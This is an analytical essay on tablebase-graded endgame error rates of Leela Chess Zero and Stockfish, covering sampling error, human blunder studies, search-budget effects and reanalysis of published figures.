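Such a test would catch slow play, but it would also penalize sensible moves, such as taking a rook when a quicker mate is available. An engine that follows Syzygy's DTZ would do badly too, because those tables are not designed to give the fastest mate, as revoof explains.

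Centipawn loss, the amount by which a move lowers an engine's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, is more common in chess analysis. Sadmine and colleagues calculated it for four-piece positions in which one engine erred and the other did not. The average was −408 when Leela was wrong and 282 when Stockfish was wrong, with standard deviations of 1,739 and 1,476. These are four or five times the size of the averages, so a few extreme evaluations can dominate the result.

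Anderson and colleagues labeled human errors using exact tablebase values rather than engine evaluations. An engine may score one move higher than another even though both lead to the same result, and they found no clear rule for deciding when such a difference counts as an error. Any rule would mix the player's mistakes with the quirks of the engine's evaluation. They also considered a softer definition, under which a player errs by choosing a draw that is easy for the opponent to hold over one that opponents often lose, but they did not adopt it because it would require data on what opponents actually do.

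All of these methods grade one move at a time, and none directly measures whether an engine can finish a game. An engine that moves its rook back and forth in a won position makes no move errors and still fails to win. Recording the distance to mate helps only partly, because an engine might shorten the mate in nearly all positions and still cycle among a few. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule while preserving a win.

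To find out, one has to play out the ending against a perfect defender. Haque describes such an experiment by Lassabe and colleagues (2006), who used genetic programming to build a KRk player from simple chess patterns. It won all 17 endings it played against Nalimov's tables, taking 11 moves on average where perfect play would have taken 9.

Whole games need more engine moves for each result, and the positions in them depend on the engine's earlier choices. One can instead predict the results from the one-move error rate by assuming that every move carries the same independent risk. With an error rate of 0.01% per move, a win that takes 66 moves would then go wrong with probability 1 − 0.9999^66, or about 0.7%. If errors are concentrated in a few kinds of position, some endings will be much riskier than that and others will be almost safe. The calculation also leaves out wins that fail through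 lack of progress.

### Sampling error

Testing every position in an ending gives an error rate with no sampling error. Haque's figure for KQRkq comes from a 1% sample, so it would vary slightly from sample to sample. For an error rate p measured on n random positions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.000278 and n = 830,716, this is about 0.0018 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 0.0278% give a 95% interval of roughly 0.024% to 0.031%.

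The 231 errors in the sample scale up to an estimated total of about 23,000 in the whole of KQRkq, give or take 3,000. Errors may cluster in similar positions, but this doesn't affect the interval because Haque drew the positions independently. It would matter if the positions came from the same game. The interval covers only sampling error within KQRkq, for one network at one budget, and gives no information about other five-piece endings.

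The formula fails when an engine makes no errors in the sample. With p = 0 the standard error is also zero, as though the sample had proved that the engine is perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. The chance of seeing no errors in n random positions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

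Finding no errors in 1,000 positions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. For 830,716 positions the limit would be 0.00036%, which still allows about 300 errors in the whole of KQRkq. The approximation is crude for 17 games, where the exact equation gives a limit of 16%. Even if Lassabe and colleagues had picked their endings at random, their player could have failed in nearly one ending in six and still had a 5% chance of winning all 17.

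### Grading human moves

Anderson and colleagues used the same definition of an error to study people. They had about 200 million games by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) and about a million tournament games by top players. They extracted every position with at most six pieces and dropped those in which the player to move was lost, which left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They graded each move with a six-piece tablebase. They concentrated on games with three minutes per player for the amateurs.

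Their measure of difficulty is much simpler than decision depth. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are errors, its "blunder potential" is b/n, the chance that a random move is an error. In the KRk position above, only one of White's twenty moves throws away the win, so the blunder potential is 0.05. They excluded positions where b = 0, as Haque's filter does.

A model with one parameter fits the results fairly well. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular correct move as any particular error. The chance of an error is then

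b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. In a position where one of twenty moves is an error, the model gives an error rate of 0.35% for the amateurs and 0.05% for the top players. If nineteen of the twenty are errors, the rates rise to 56% and 16%.

The position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an amateur would err, using equal numbers of errors and correct moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding more information about the position raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the remaining time 53%, and adding either to the information about the position did not improve on 75%. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, an increase of 0.2 in blunder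 potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did.

Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, using 25 positions with over 500 errors each, rating alone predicted errors with 62% accuracy. They also found a few common positions in which stronger players erred more often than weaker ones.

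These results are a good reason not to compare a human error rate from games with an engine's error rate on random positions. If the choice of positions can outweigh 600 rating points among people, it could easily distort the comparison with an engine. A fair comparison would give the engine the same positions the people faced. Haque didn't report blunder potential, but it would be easy to calculate because the thesis database lists the winning, drawing and losing moves for every position.

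## Error rates of Leela Chess Zero with three, four and five pieces

Haque tested Leela Chess Zero on nine complete endings with three or four pieces and on a 1% sample of the five-piece ending KQRkq. Without any search, a strong Leela network from 2021 chose a wrong move in about 1 of every 430 non-trivial four-piece positions. With 1,600 simulations per move, it chose a wrong move in about 1 of every 230,000. In KQRkq, its error rate was 1 in 54 without search and 1 in 3,600 with 1,600 simulations.

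### Two snapshots of one training run

Haque ran version 0.27 of Leela Chess Zero on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, with two networks from a training run called T60. During such a run, the project updates the network using games the network has played against itself, and saves a snapshot after each update. The strong network, number 608927, was the best snapshot the run had produced by 2 May 2021. The weak network, number 600060, had been updated only 60 times since it played at random.

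Their ratings, 3062 and 1717 Elo, come from games between Leela networks, so they don't correspond to human ratings. As a rough guide to the weak network's level, Lichess' *Learn with Leela!* put a slightly earlier T60 snapshot at about 1700 to 1800 on the site's own scale, the level of a decent amateur.

The strong network is also larger, with 30 blocks of layers that compute 384 features for each square, while the weak one has 24 blocks and 320 features. The main body of the strong network therefore has about 1.8 times as many weights. T60 changed to the larger size at snapshot 606512, according to Leela Chess Zero's published list of networks. Haque uses the comparison to measure the effect of more training. Thousands of further updates probably account for most of the difference in error rates, but some of it may come from size.

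Leela uses 800 simulations per move in its training games, but for the T60 run this number is only an average. According to Leela Chess Zero's *End of era* (2019), T60 replaced the fixed budget with a rule to search less in obvious positions and more in complicated ones.

Both networks are now old. T60 was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project switched to transformers, the type used in language models, in 2022. The project now files T60 under "legacy nets", and Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists BT4 as the network it sends to engine competitions. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that the newer networks solve more chess puzzles as they get larger. They would probably make fewer endgame errors than the 2021 network too, but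 we can't work out how many fewer from puzzle scores.

### Errors in each ending

The table gives Haque's error counts. "Raw" means the policy head's top choice, with no search.

| Ending | Positions tested | Strong, raw | Strong, 400 | Strong, 800 | Strong, 1,600 | Weak, raw | Weak, 400 | Weak, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 13 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
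| KRk | 24,692 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 4,429 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 1,547 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 644 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 19,066 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 18,756 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 35,549 |
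| All four-piece | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 79,991 |

With three pieces, the strong network made five errors, all in KPk. Each turned a win into a draw, since Black has only a king and cannot win. A search of 400 simulations removed all five. Even the weak network made no errors in these endings at 800 simulations. Play counts as perfect here if it never worsens the result.

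Error rates varied widely among the four-piece endings. In KPkp the strong network's raw error rate was 0.44%, more than 40 times its rate in KRkr (0.010%). KPkp accounted for 44% of the strong network's raw errors with four pieces and 58% of those that remained at 1,600 simulations.

An endgame with more raw errors can have fewer left after search. KPkq had about 1.5 times as many raw errors as KQkr, but after 400 simulations it had 13 errors left and KQkr had 46.

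Haque seems to have counted colour-swapped copies separately in KQkq and KRkr, as in KPkp, so the counts for all three endings are probably almost twice as high as they should be. KQkq and KRkr each have at most 462 × 62 × 61 = 1,747,284 distinct positions, because the kings have 462 arrangements and the other two pieces then have 62 and 61 free squares. Haque's totals for both endings exceed this limit, even though they leave out trivial positions. The thesis also lists 17 KPkp positions in which every search spoiled a correct raw move, and seven pairs in the list differ only by a swap of colours and, in some cases, a reflection.

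Halving the positions and errors in these three endings lowers the four-piece error rate of the raw strong network from 0.23% to 0.22%. At 1,600 simulations, the rate falls from 0.00043% to 0.00037%. The duplicates therefore make little difference to the comparisons between networks and simulation budgets.

### What training and search each contribute

The raw weak network erred in 10% of the four-piece positions, 43 times as often as the raw strong one. Haque gives no figure for random moves, so we can't tell how much of the game the weak network had already learned. Haque and colleagues later summarized the improvement as 20 to 80 times. This is right for five of the six endings, but in KRkr the errors fell by a factor of about 700, from 177,263 to 252.

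Search helped the strong network more than the weak one. With four pieces, 400 simulations cut the weak network's errors by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. At 1,600 simulations, the weak network made about 900 times as many errors as the strong one.

Haque's explanation is that a better policy gives the search a more accurate starting point. That seems plausible, because the policy head decides which moves the search looks at first. But training also improves the value head, whose estimates the search averages, and Haque's experiment changed both at once. One could separate their effects by pairing the strong network's policy head with the weak network's value head, and the other way round.

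Overall, training reduced errors more than 1,600 simulations did. The weak network made 79,991 four-piece errors with that much search, while the strong network made 47,581 with none. KQkr and KPkp are exceptions. In KQkr, the weak network with search made 1,547 errors, compared with 4,011 for the strong network without search. A possible explanation, which Haque did not test, is that many KQkr decisions depend on short tactics, such as a check that wins the rook, which search can find even with a weak network.

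### How fast errors fall with more search

Haque also gives average error rates for the strong network by number of pieces:

| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (KQRkq sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw) | 0.0092% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Each average is the total number of errors divided by the total number of positions, so endings with more positions have more influence. KPkr makes up 27% of the four-piece positions and KQkr less than 8%. Giving the six endings equal weight would lower the raw four-piece figure slightly, to 0.21%.

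The first 400 simulations have the largest effect, removing 98.5% of the raw network's errors with four pieces and 95% in KQRkq. These are net figures, since search also introduces a few errors where the raw network was right.

Between 400 and 1,600 simulations, four-piece errors fell from 714 to 89, a factor of 8, or about 2.8 per doubling of the budget. In the KQRkq sample, errors fell only from about 712 to about 231, a factor of 3.1. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because even if we treat the two KQRkq counts as independent, the 95% interval for the factor is about 2.7 to 3.6.

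One way to compare these rates is to suppose that errors E fall as a power of the number of simulations N, so that E is proportional to N^(−a). Then

a = ln(E₄₀₀ / E₁₆₀₀) / ln 4.

This gives a ≈ 1.5 for the strong network with four pieces and a ≈ 0.8 in KQRkq. For the weak network with four pieces, a ≈ 0.55, since quadrupling the budget only about halved its errors. The larger budget therefore reduced errors by the largest factor where the engine was already most accurate.

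If the trend in KQRkq continued, its error rate would fall to the four-piece level of 0.0004% at about 270,000 simulations. I wouldn't put much weight on this number, because the trend was measured over only a fourfold range of budgets and 270,000 is about 170 times the largest of them. The remaining errors may also need unusually many simulations to correct. In one KQRkq position that Haque followed further, the search settled on a winning move only after about 80,000 simulations.

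The eightfold fall in four-piece errors comes mostly from KPkp, where they fell from 423 to 52, and KPkr, where they fell from 196 to 26. In KQkr they fell from 46 to 1, but in KPkq only from 13 to 4, about the same factor as in KQRkq. So few errors remain that a neighbouring snapshot of the network might well give different factors for individual endings.

Haque, Wei and Müller write in their conference paper that deeper search consistently helps. With deeper search, the strong network's total errors fell consistently in every ending that had errors left to remove, but its errors in won and drawn positions, counted separately, did not always fall. In the drawn positions of KQkq, the published rates correspond to 6 errors at 400 simulations, 9 at 800 and 6 at 1,600. In the won positions, errors fell from 30 to 15 to none.

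### Wins and draws

Haque reports the strong network's error rates for won and drawn positions separately:

| Ending | Wins, raw | Draws, raw | Wins, 1,600 | Draws, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% | 0 | 0.0005% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% | 0 | 0.0012% |
| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% | 0.0015% | 0.0003% |
| KQRkq (sample) | 1.14% | 5.19% | 0.011% | 0.105% |

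Draws were much harder in KQRkq. Only 18% of the sampled positions are draws, but they account for about half of the raw errors and two thirds of the errors at 1,600 simulations. Search reduced the error rate by a factor of about 100 in won positions but only about 50 in drawn ones.

The table leaves out KPkq and KPkr because their published error rates can't be right as printed. An ending's overall error rate is an average of its rates for wins and draws, weighted by the number of each, so it must lie between them. For KPkq, the conference paper gives raw error rates of 0.00118% for wins and 0.00294% for draws, but 6,132 errors in 4,320,585 positions is an overall rate of 0.142%. For KPkr, it gives 0.202% for wins and 0.00122% for draws, but the counts give an overall rate of 0.240%. The thesis reports the rates as logarithms, which have the same problem.

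The KPkq figures seem to be fractions printed as percentages, so they need multiplying by 100. The KPkr figures seem to be in the wrong order, with wins and draws alternating for each budget instead of all the wins coming first. One KPkq entry, printed as "10.07e-6", also has to be read as 1.07e-6. These corrections are a reconstruction, but with them the rates match the error counts at all four budgets to within rounding. The raw error rates become 0.118% for wins and 0.294% for draws in KPkq, and 0.202% for wins and 0.411% for draws in KPkr.

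This changes Haque's conclusion that errors are more frequent in won positions in most cases. On the repaired figures, the raw network did worse in drawn positions in four of the six four-piece endings, although the difference in KPkp is tiny. Across all six endings combined, the raw error rate is about 0.22% for wins and 0.25% for draws, and at 1,600 simulations both are about 0.0004%. So with four pieces, neither kind of position was clearly harder overall.

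The differences between individual endings are much larger, and the network seems to have erred more often in positions whose result was unusual for their material. In KQkq and KRkr, where both sides have the same material and a draw is the most common result, it did worse in won positions. In KQkr, KPkq, KPkr and KQRkq, where one side is much stronger and normally wins, it did worse in drawn positions. In KPkp, wins for White, wins for Black and draws each make up about a third of legal positions, and the two error rates are almost equal.

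There are at least two possible reasons for this. The network may have seen fewer examples of the exceptions in training, which would agree with Haque's finding that raw errors are more frequent at decision depths with few positions. Or the exceptions may leave less room for error. A drawn position in KQkr may have only one or two moves that hold the draw, in which case even a player with no bias towards the usual result would go wrong more often. One could test this with Haque's database by comparing won and drawn positions in which the same proportion of legal moves worsen the result.

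### The number of pieces

The raw network's error rate rises 25-fold from three pieces to four, and another 8-fold from four to five. At 1,600 simulations, the error rate in the five-piece endgame KQRkq is more than 60 times the four-piece average. Haque concludes that both the raw network and the search get worse with more pieces.

The step from four to five pieces is weak evidence for that conclusion because it depends on a single ending, KQRkq. Haque chose it partly for its long wins, up to 131 plies from mate, which ensured that the sample would contain positions that are difficult for people. KQRkq is one of 110 five-piece endings, counting mirror-image material such as KQRkq and KQkqr once, and by Kryukov's count it makes up less than half a percent of five-piece positions.

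Error rates vary so much among the smaller endings that testing only one ending for each number of pieces can be misleading. If KRkr had been the only four-piece ending in the test, the raw error rate would have been almost the same with four pieces as with three, but with only KPkp it would have been almost 50 times as high. KPk, which has three pieces, has a higher raw error rate (0.058%) than KRkr.

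A somewhat fairer method is to compare each ending with the smaller ones left when one piece is removed. Removing the rook from KQRkq leaves KQkq, and removing a queen from KQkq leaves KQk. The raw error rate falls from 1.86% to 0.15% to zero. In all eleven such comparisons that Haque's data allow, the larger ending has the higher raw error rate.

The eleven agreements give Haque's conclusion some support, but it is limited. Six of the comparisons involve KQk or KRk, where the strong network made no raw errors, so a single error in the larger ending was enough to produce the expected result. An extra piece also changes the balance of the ending. KQkq is usually a draw, but with an additional rook White usually wins.

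Results from a later version of the engine include a counterexample. Sadmine and colleagues found that the raw network erred in 1.14% of won positions in KQRkp and 1.17% in KRkp, so the extra queen made no noticeable difference. Measuring the effect of piece count itself would require sampling positions from all 30 four-piece endings and all 110 five-piece endings, not just a few. Haque lists tests on more endings with five or more pieces as future work.

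## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero on the same endings

Haque tested only Leela. Two years later, Sadmine and colleagues gave the same positions to Leela (version 0.29) and Stockfish (version 15.1). They used four three-piece endings, seven four-piece endings and a 1% sample of six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela's lead on these averages depends on how one combines the endings, and probably neither engine was playing near full strength.

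### Error rates without search

The table gives each engine's error rate in won and drawn positions. It omits KBk and KNk, which are always drawn.

| Ending | Positions | Stockfish, wins | Leela, wins | Stockfish, draws | Leela, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQk | 20,977 | 0.11% | 0.96% | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,755 | 0 | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
| KQkb | 922,694 | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| KQkq | 2,228,251 | 1.93% | 1.57% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
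| KQkr | 939,984 | 0.96% | 0.79% | 9.65% | 4.60% |
| KRkr | 2,677,696 | 1.63% | 0.23% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| KPkp | 569,812 | 1.60% | 1.82% | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| KRkp | 1,509,088 | 3.56% | 1.17% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| KQkp | 1,100,711 | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| KQBkp | 1,303,137 | 0.40% | 1.14% | 0.09% | 0.62% |
| KQNkp | 1,413,749 | 0.62% | 1.04% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| KQRkp | 962,437 | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
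| KRBkp | 1,613,109 | 0.92% | 1.29% | 1.35% | 1.16% |
| KRNkp | 1,363,589 | 1.49% | 1.78% | 1.77% | 2.19% |
| KBNkp | 1,619,214 | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.50% | 3.55% |

With three pieces, Stockfish made 19 errors and Leela 196. With four pieces, Leela had the lower error rate, 0.88% against Stockfish's 1.48%. It did better in the drawn positions of all seven four-piece endings and in the won positions of four of them. With five pieces the two were almost level, at 1.63% for Stockfish and 1.69% for Leela. Stockfish had the lower combined rate for wins and draws in every five-piece ending except KBNkp.

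Counted this way, Stockfish did better in nine of the fifteen endings in the table, but its average error rate is higher. KRkp and KBNkp are mostly responsible, accounting for 49% of its errors. Without those two endings, Stockfish's error rate would be 0.94% and Leela's 0.96%.

The averages also mix complete four-piece endings with a 1% sample of the five-piece ones. If each sampled position counted for the hundred it represents, the five-piece endings would dominate the averages and Stockfish would be slightly ahead overall, with an error rate of 1.63% against Leela's 1.69%. The five-piece sample has over eight million positions, so sampling error is far too small to matter. The choice of endings matters much more, because in all six five-piece endings Black has a single pawn and White has two pieces chosen from queen, rook, bishop and knight.

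Sadmine and colleagues conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws are easier for Leela. The claim about Leela isn't true of each ending separately. Leela had a higher error rate in draws than in wins in seven of the thirteen endings with four or five pieces. Its average error rate for draws is low because KQkq and KRkr, where it rarely spoiled a draw, make up more than half of all the drawn positions. Those two endings are probably also overcounted. Each has more positions in the table than the 1,747,284 that can be distinct, so colour-swapped duplicates seem to remain, as they did in Haque's data.

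### The effect of 400 nodes

Sadmine and colleagues repeated the test with up to 400 nodes, which are positions the engine reaches in its search, on four sets of endings (drawn KQkr, won KRkr, won KRkp and drawn KRkp). Both engines made far fewer errors and the gap between them narrowed, but Leela still did better in all four sets. The paper presents these results in a chart and gives no error counts in the text.

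Leela had already done better without search in all four sets, and the researchers chose them because the gap was large. They ran no search on endings where Stockfish had been ahead, such as KQRkp. The experiment therefore shows that a small search did not reverse Leela's largest leads, but not which engine is better with search in general.

A budget of 400 nodes is also a much heavier restriction for Stockfish than for Leela. In one example in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the engine searches about 300,000 positions per second, so 400 would take a little over a millisecond. From the starting position, one version of Stockfish reached a nominal depth of only three plies in 400 nodes, and another reached five. Fluri and colleagues considered Leela superhuman at 400 simulations.

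### What Stockfish's "raw policy" was

Sadmine and colleagues describe the test without search as a comparison of the two engines' policy networks, but Stockfish has no equivalent of Leela's policy head. Its network evaluates a position, so choosing a move requires applying the network to the positions that the moves lead to. They don't explain how they used it to choose a move.

The most likely answer is a search to depth 1. In Stockfish's documentation, a depth-1 search from the starting position visits 20 nodes, one for each of White's legal moves. At this depth, Stockfish evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation. If captures are possible after a move, it searches some of them before evaluating, which is called a quiescence search.

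If this is what happened, Stockfish used a small network to evaluate the position after each move, a one-ply search, while the policy head of Leela's large network chose a move from the current position alone. Leela's mode that plays the move with the best value-head evaluation would be a closer match for Stockfish's procedure. Using it would separate the question of which engine evaluates positions better from whether a policy head can do without looking ahead.

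### Whether the 2850 setting weakened Stockfish

The researchers wanted engines of similar strength, so they used a rating of 2850 for both, which they describe as the highest available for Stockfish. This was presumably the maximum setting of UCI_Elo, an option that makes the program play worse, since 2850 can't be Stockfish's actual strength. Version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists, according to Stockfish's FAQ. The range of UCI_Elo in the current documentation is 1320 to 3190.

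UCI_Elo has no effect unless the user also switches on UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. Sadmine and colleagues don't mention UCI_LimitStrength. If they left it off, the 2850 setting did nothing; otherwise, it weakened Stockfish's play.

The Stockfish source code from 2022 shows how. The program first converts the rating into a skill level:

level = ((Elo − 1346.6) / 143.4)^(1/0.806).

A rating of 2850 gives a level of about 18.5, and anything below 20 activates the handicap. Stockfish then chooses its move as follows:

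1. It searches for at least four candidate moves, or all the legal moves if there are fewer, and scores each one.
2. It takes the difference between the best and worst of these scores, up to a maximum of one pawn. Call this D.
3. It gives each candidate a bonus. At this level, the bonus is about 65% of the candidate's distance from the best score, plus a random amount between zero and 0.64D.
4. It plays the move with the highest total.

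Before the program adds the random amounts, a candidate that scores g below the best move is still about 0.35g behind. It can overtake the best move only if its random amount exceeds the best move's by at least that much. Since D is at most one pawn, the program never plays a move that scores more than about 0.64/0.35 ≈ 1.8 pawns below the best. (Pawns here are in the program's internal units, which differ from the ones it displays.) If there were only two legal moves and the second scored half a pawn lower, the program would play the second about 11% of the time.

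With the handicap, Stockfish would therefore still avoid most obvious blunders. The handicap would add errors where Stockfish scored a winning move and a drawing move about equally, which probably happens often when it searches only one ply ahead. The program also seeds the random amounts from the clock, so they change from run to run and nobody could reproduce the exact list of errors.

With 400 nodes, Stockfish would also have to divide a very small search among several candidates, which would weaken its play. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that searching for the four best moves instead of one weakened version 15.1 by about 199 Elo points, in games with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move.

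Even when switched on, the option can't give a one-ply search a strength of 2850. The developers calibrated it in games at that same time control, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), and the link to an outside rating list is described as "a bit weak" in the note on the change. The number is a rough rating for a handicapped Stockfish that searches normally. It is also unclear how Sadmine and colleagues applied this rating to Leela. They may have picked a network rated near 2850, but those ratings come from games between Leela networks, so the two numbers would be on different scales.

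### Why the rates can't be compared with those of 2021

Sadmine and colleagues do not name the Leela network they used, but it seems to have been much weaker than Haque's strong one. Their Leela made 9,150 errors without search in 2.7 million KRkr positions, whereas Haque's strong network made 252 in 2.4 million. In KQk, their Leela made 173 errors, more than the 109 made by Haque's weak network.

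The different rules for including positions can't explain this, because the trivial positions that Sadmine and colleagues kept can only lower an error rate. The difference must come from the network, or perhaps from the way the researchers obtained its move. The two studies don't show that Leela got worse between versions 0.27 and 0.29, because most of Leela's chess knowledge is in the network, and users can load different networks into the same version.

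This also limits what we can conclude about Stockfish from the comparison. A stronger Leela network might have beaten it in most of the five-piece endings too. Running one of Haque's networks on the 2023 positions could test this.

### Errors when the last pawn is under attack

Sadmine and colleagues looked separately at won positions in eight endings where Black has only a king and a pawn. A human player would usually expect to win these easily by capturing the pawn. They report that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the pawn is under attack. They single out KQRkp as a concern because the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish erred.

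That percentage answers a different question. It is the share of errors that occurred with the pawn attacked, while the useful number is the share of attacked-pawn positions in which the engine erred. The first can be high simply because the engine makes very few errors in other positions. We can calculate the error rates from the counts and percentages in the paper:

| Ending | Stockfish, attacked | Stockfish, safe | Leela, attacked | Leela, safe |
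|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRkp | 1.24% | 4.48% | 0.14% | 1.59% |
| KQkp | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.51% | 1.03% |
| KQBkp | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.89% | 1.43% |
| KQNkp | 0.52% | 0.71% | 0.81% | 1.26% |
| KQRkp | 0.39% | 0.08% | 1.01% | 1.32% |
| KRBkp | 0.54% | 1.18% | 0.60% | 1.78% |
| KRNkp | 0.67% | 1.95% | 0.65% | 2.41% |
| KBNkp | 4.57% | 4.24% | 2.08% | 3.88% |

In KQRkp, Stockfish erred in 0.39% of positions with an attacked pawn and 0.08% of the others. The 0.39% is ordinary, since the rate with an attacked pawn is between 0.37% and 0.52% in all four endings where White has a queen. The rate when the pawn was not attacked is unusually low, with only about 310 errors in 395,000 positions.

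Contrary to the paper's summary, Leela made more errors with the pawn attacked in KQRkp than Stockfish did, about 5,400 against 2,080. Leela also made more of these errors in four of the other seven endings. Its total across all eight was lower, about 30,200 against 34,100, but only because of KBNkp, where Leela made about 7,300 and Stockfish 16,100. The summary seems to rest on attacked pawns making up a smaller share of Leela's errors in every ending, which does not show that Leela made fewer such errors.

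In KRkp, where White has only a rook, the pattern for Stockfish is reversed. It erred in 1.24% of positions with an attacked pawn and 4.48% of those with a safe one. One would expect this if taking the pawn is usually the right move and easy to find.

Stalemate may explain why KQRkp is different. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c7 and a rook on h1, Black has a king on a8 and a pawn on h3, and it is White's move. If the rook takes the pawn, White is a queen and rook up, but Black has no legal move and the game is drawn. Moving the king to f2 wins, because Black has to push the pawn to h2 and White then mates by moving the rook to a1. A one-ply search that then follows only captures could easily miss the stalemate and take the pawn.

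The same weakness would account for Stockfish's 19 errors in KQk. White can spoil a win there only by losing the queen or giving stalemate, and a program that follows captures should notice that it is losing the queen. This explanation is still a guess, since the paper doesn't list the positions. Counting how many of the errors in KQRkp leave Black without a legal move would be an easy test.

### What the centipawn figures measure

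Sadmine and colleagues also claim that Leela recognizes weak positions better than Stockfish. They base this on the average centipawn loss in four-piece positions where only one engine erred, which was −408 for Leela's errors and 282 for Stockfish's. They take both numbers to mean that the engine recognized its move as very weak, and Leela's larger absolute value to mean that Leela evaluated its mistakes more accurately.

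The opposite signs make this reading doubtful. If a positive loss means the move lowered the evaluation, a negative loss means the move raised it, so Leela would have rated its errors as improvements. The signs might instead depend on which side the evaluation was scored for or which engine supplied it, but the paper specifies neither.

Leela's policy head picks the move and its value head evaluates the result, so Leela could play a move that it also evaluates as bad. If Stockfish chose its moves with a one-ply search, it had no such separate check, because it would judge the move with the same evaluation that picked it.

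Even with consistent signs, the two averages would be hard to compare, because they come from different sets of positions and the two engines calculate centipawns differently. A larger average is also not necessarily more accurate. When a win becomes a draw, an accurate evaluation should drop to about zero, so the size of the drop depends on how high the engine had rated the win.

A better test would be whether, in each position where an engine erred, its evaluation is higher after a correct move than after the error. The share of positions where it is higher would be comparable between the two engines because it doesn't depend on the scale of their evaluations.

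### Newer versions of both engines

A limited search for later work, up to October 2026, found none that used tablebases to grade Stockfish releases after 15.1 or Leela's transformer networks. Such work may exist, especially for Leela, which the search covered less thoroughly. Both engines have changed a lot since the earlier work.

Stockfish's release announcements report gains over the previous major version of up to 50 Elo points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19. The evaluation network's architecture also changed, from its fifth version, introduced in Stockfish 15.1, to its sixteenth in Stockfish 19. Stockfish 16.1 removed the old handwritten evaluation and added a second, smaller network. Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network because it did badly in some positions.

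The Elo gains can't be converted into an endgame error rate because they come from whole games played with a normal search. An engine could win more of these games by improving only its openings and middlegames. The newer versions probably make fewer errors in the tested endings, but how many fewer is unknown.

Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, complains that the current Stockfish often evaluates drawn endings as exactly 0.00 even without tablebases, so he can't use it to find drawn positions that are difficult for a human opponent. De Man agrees that it usually identifies such positions as draws. These are informal impressions from experienced users, and an engine that recognizes a draw must still find a move that keeps it.

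The developers are still working on endgame problems. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a search change that came out of an investigation into "search explosions and endgame paralysis". They accepted it after a test of 434,784 games, in which the new version won 111,417 and lost 110,528. Since the developers can detect such a small difference from match results, they have little need to count tablebase errors, which may partly explain why nobody seems to have published newer figures.

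Repeating the 2023 test on current versions would not be difficult, but the researcher should leave Stockfish's strength limit off and report the exact command sent to the engine. Stockfish still includes the strength limit, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) describes a bug in that feature that could make the engine crash or return an illegal move in endings when the user had also switched on tablebases.

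## Why a strong network and search still choose wrong moves

Haque traced several of Leela's errors through the search, one simulation at a time. Search could correct the errors that came from the policy head almost at once, but those from the value head could persist for thousands of simulations because the search relies on the value head to tell good moves from bad ones.

### How the search divides its simulations

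At each position s on its way down the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the largest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule in this form for Leela. The terms are:

- Q(s, a) is the average of the value head's estimates for all the positions the search has evaluated below move a. It runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. Checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule count at their exact value.
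- P(s, a) is the prior probability from the policy head.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a so far, and N(s) is the total for all moves in s.
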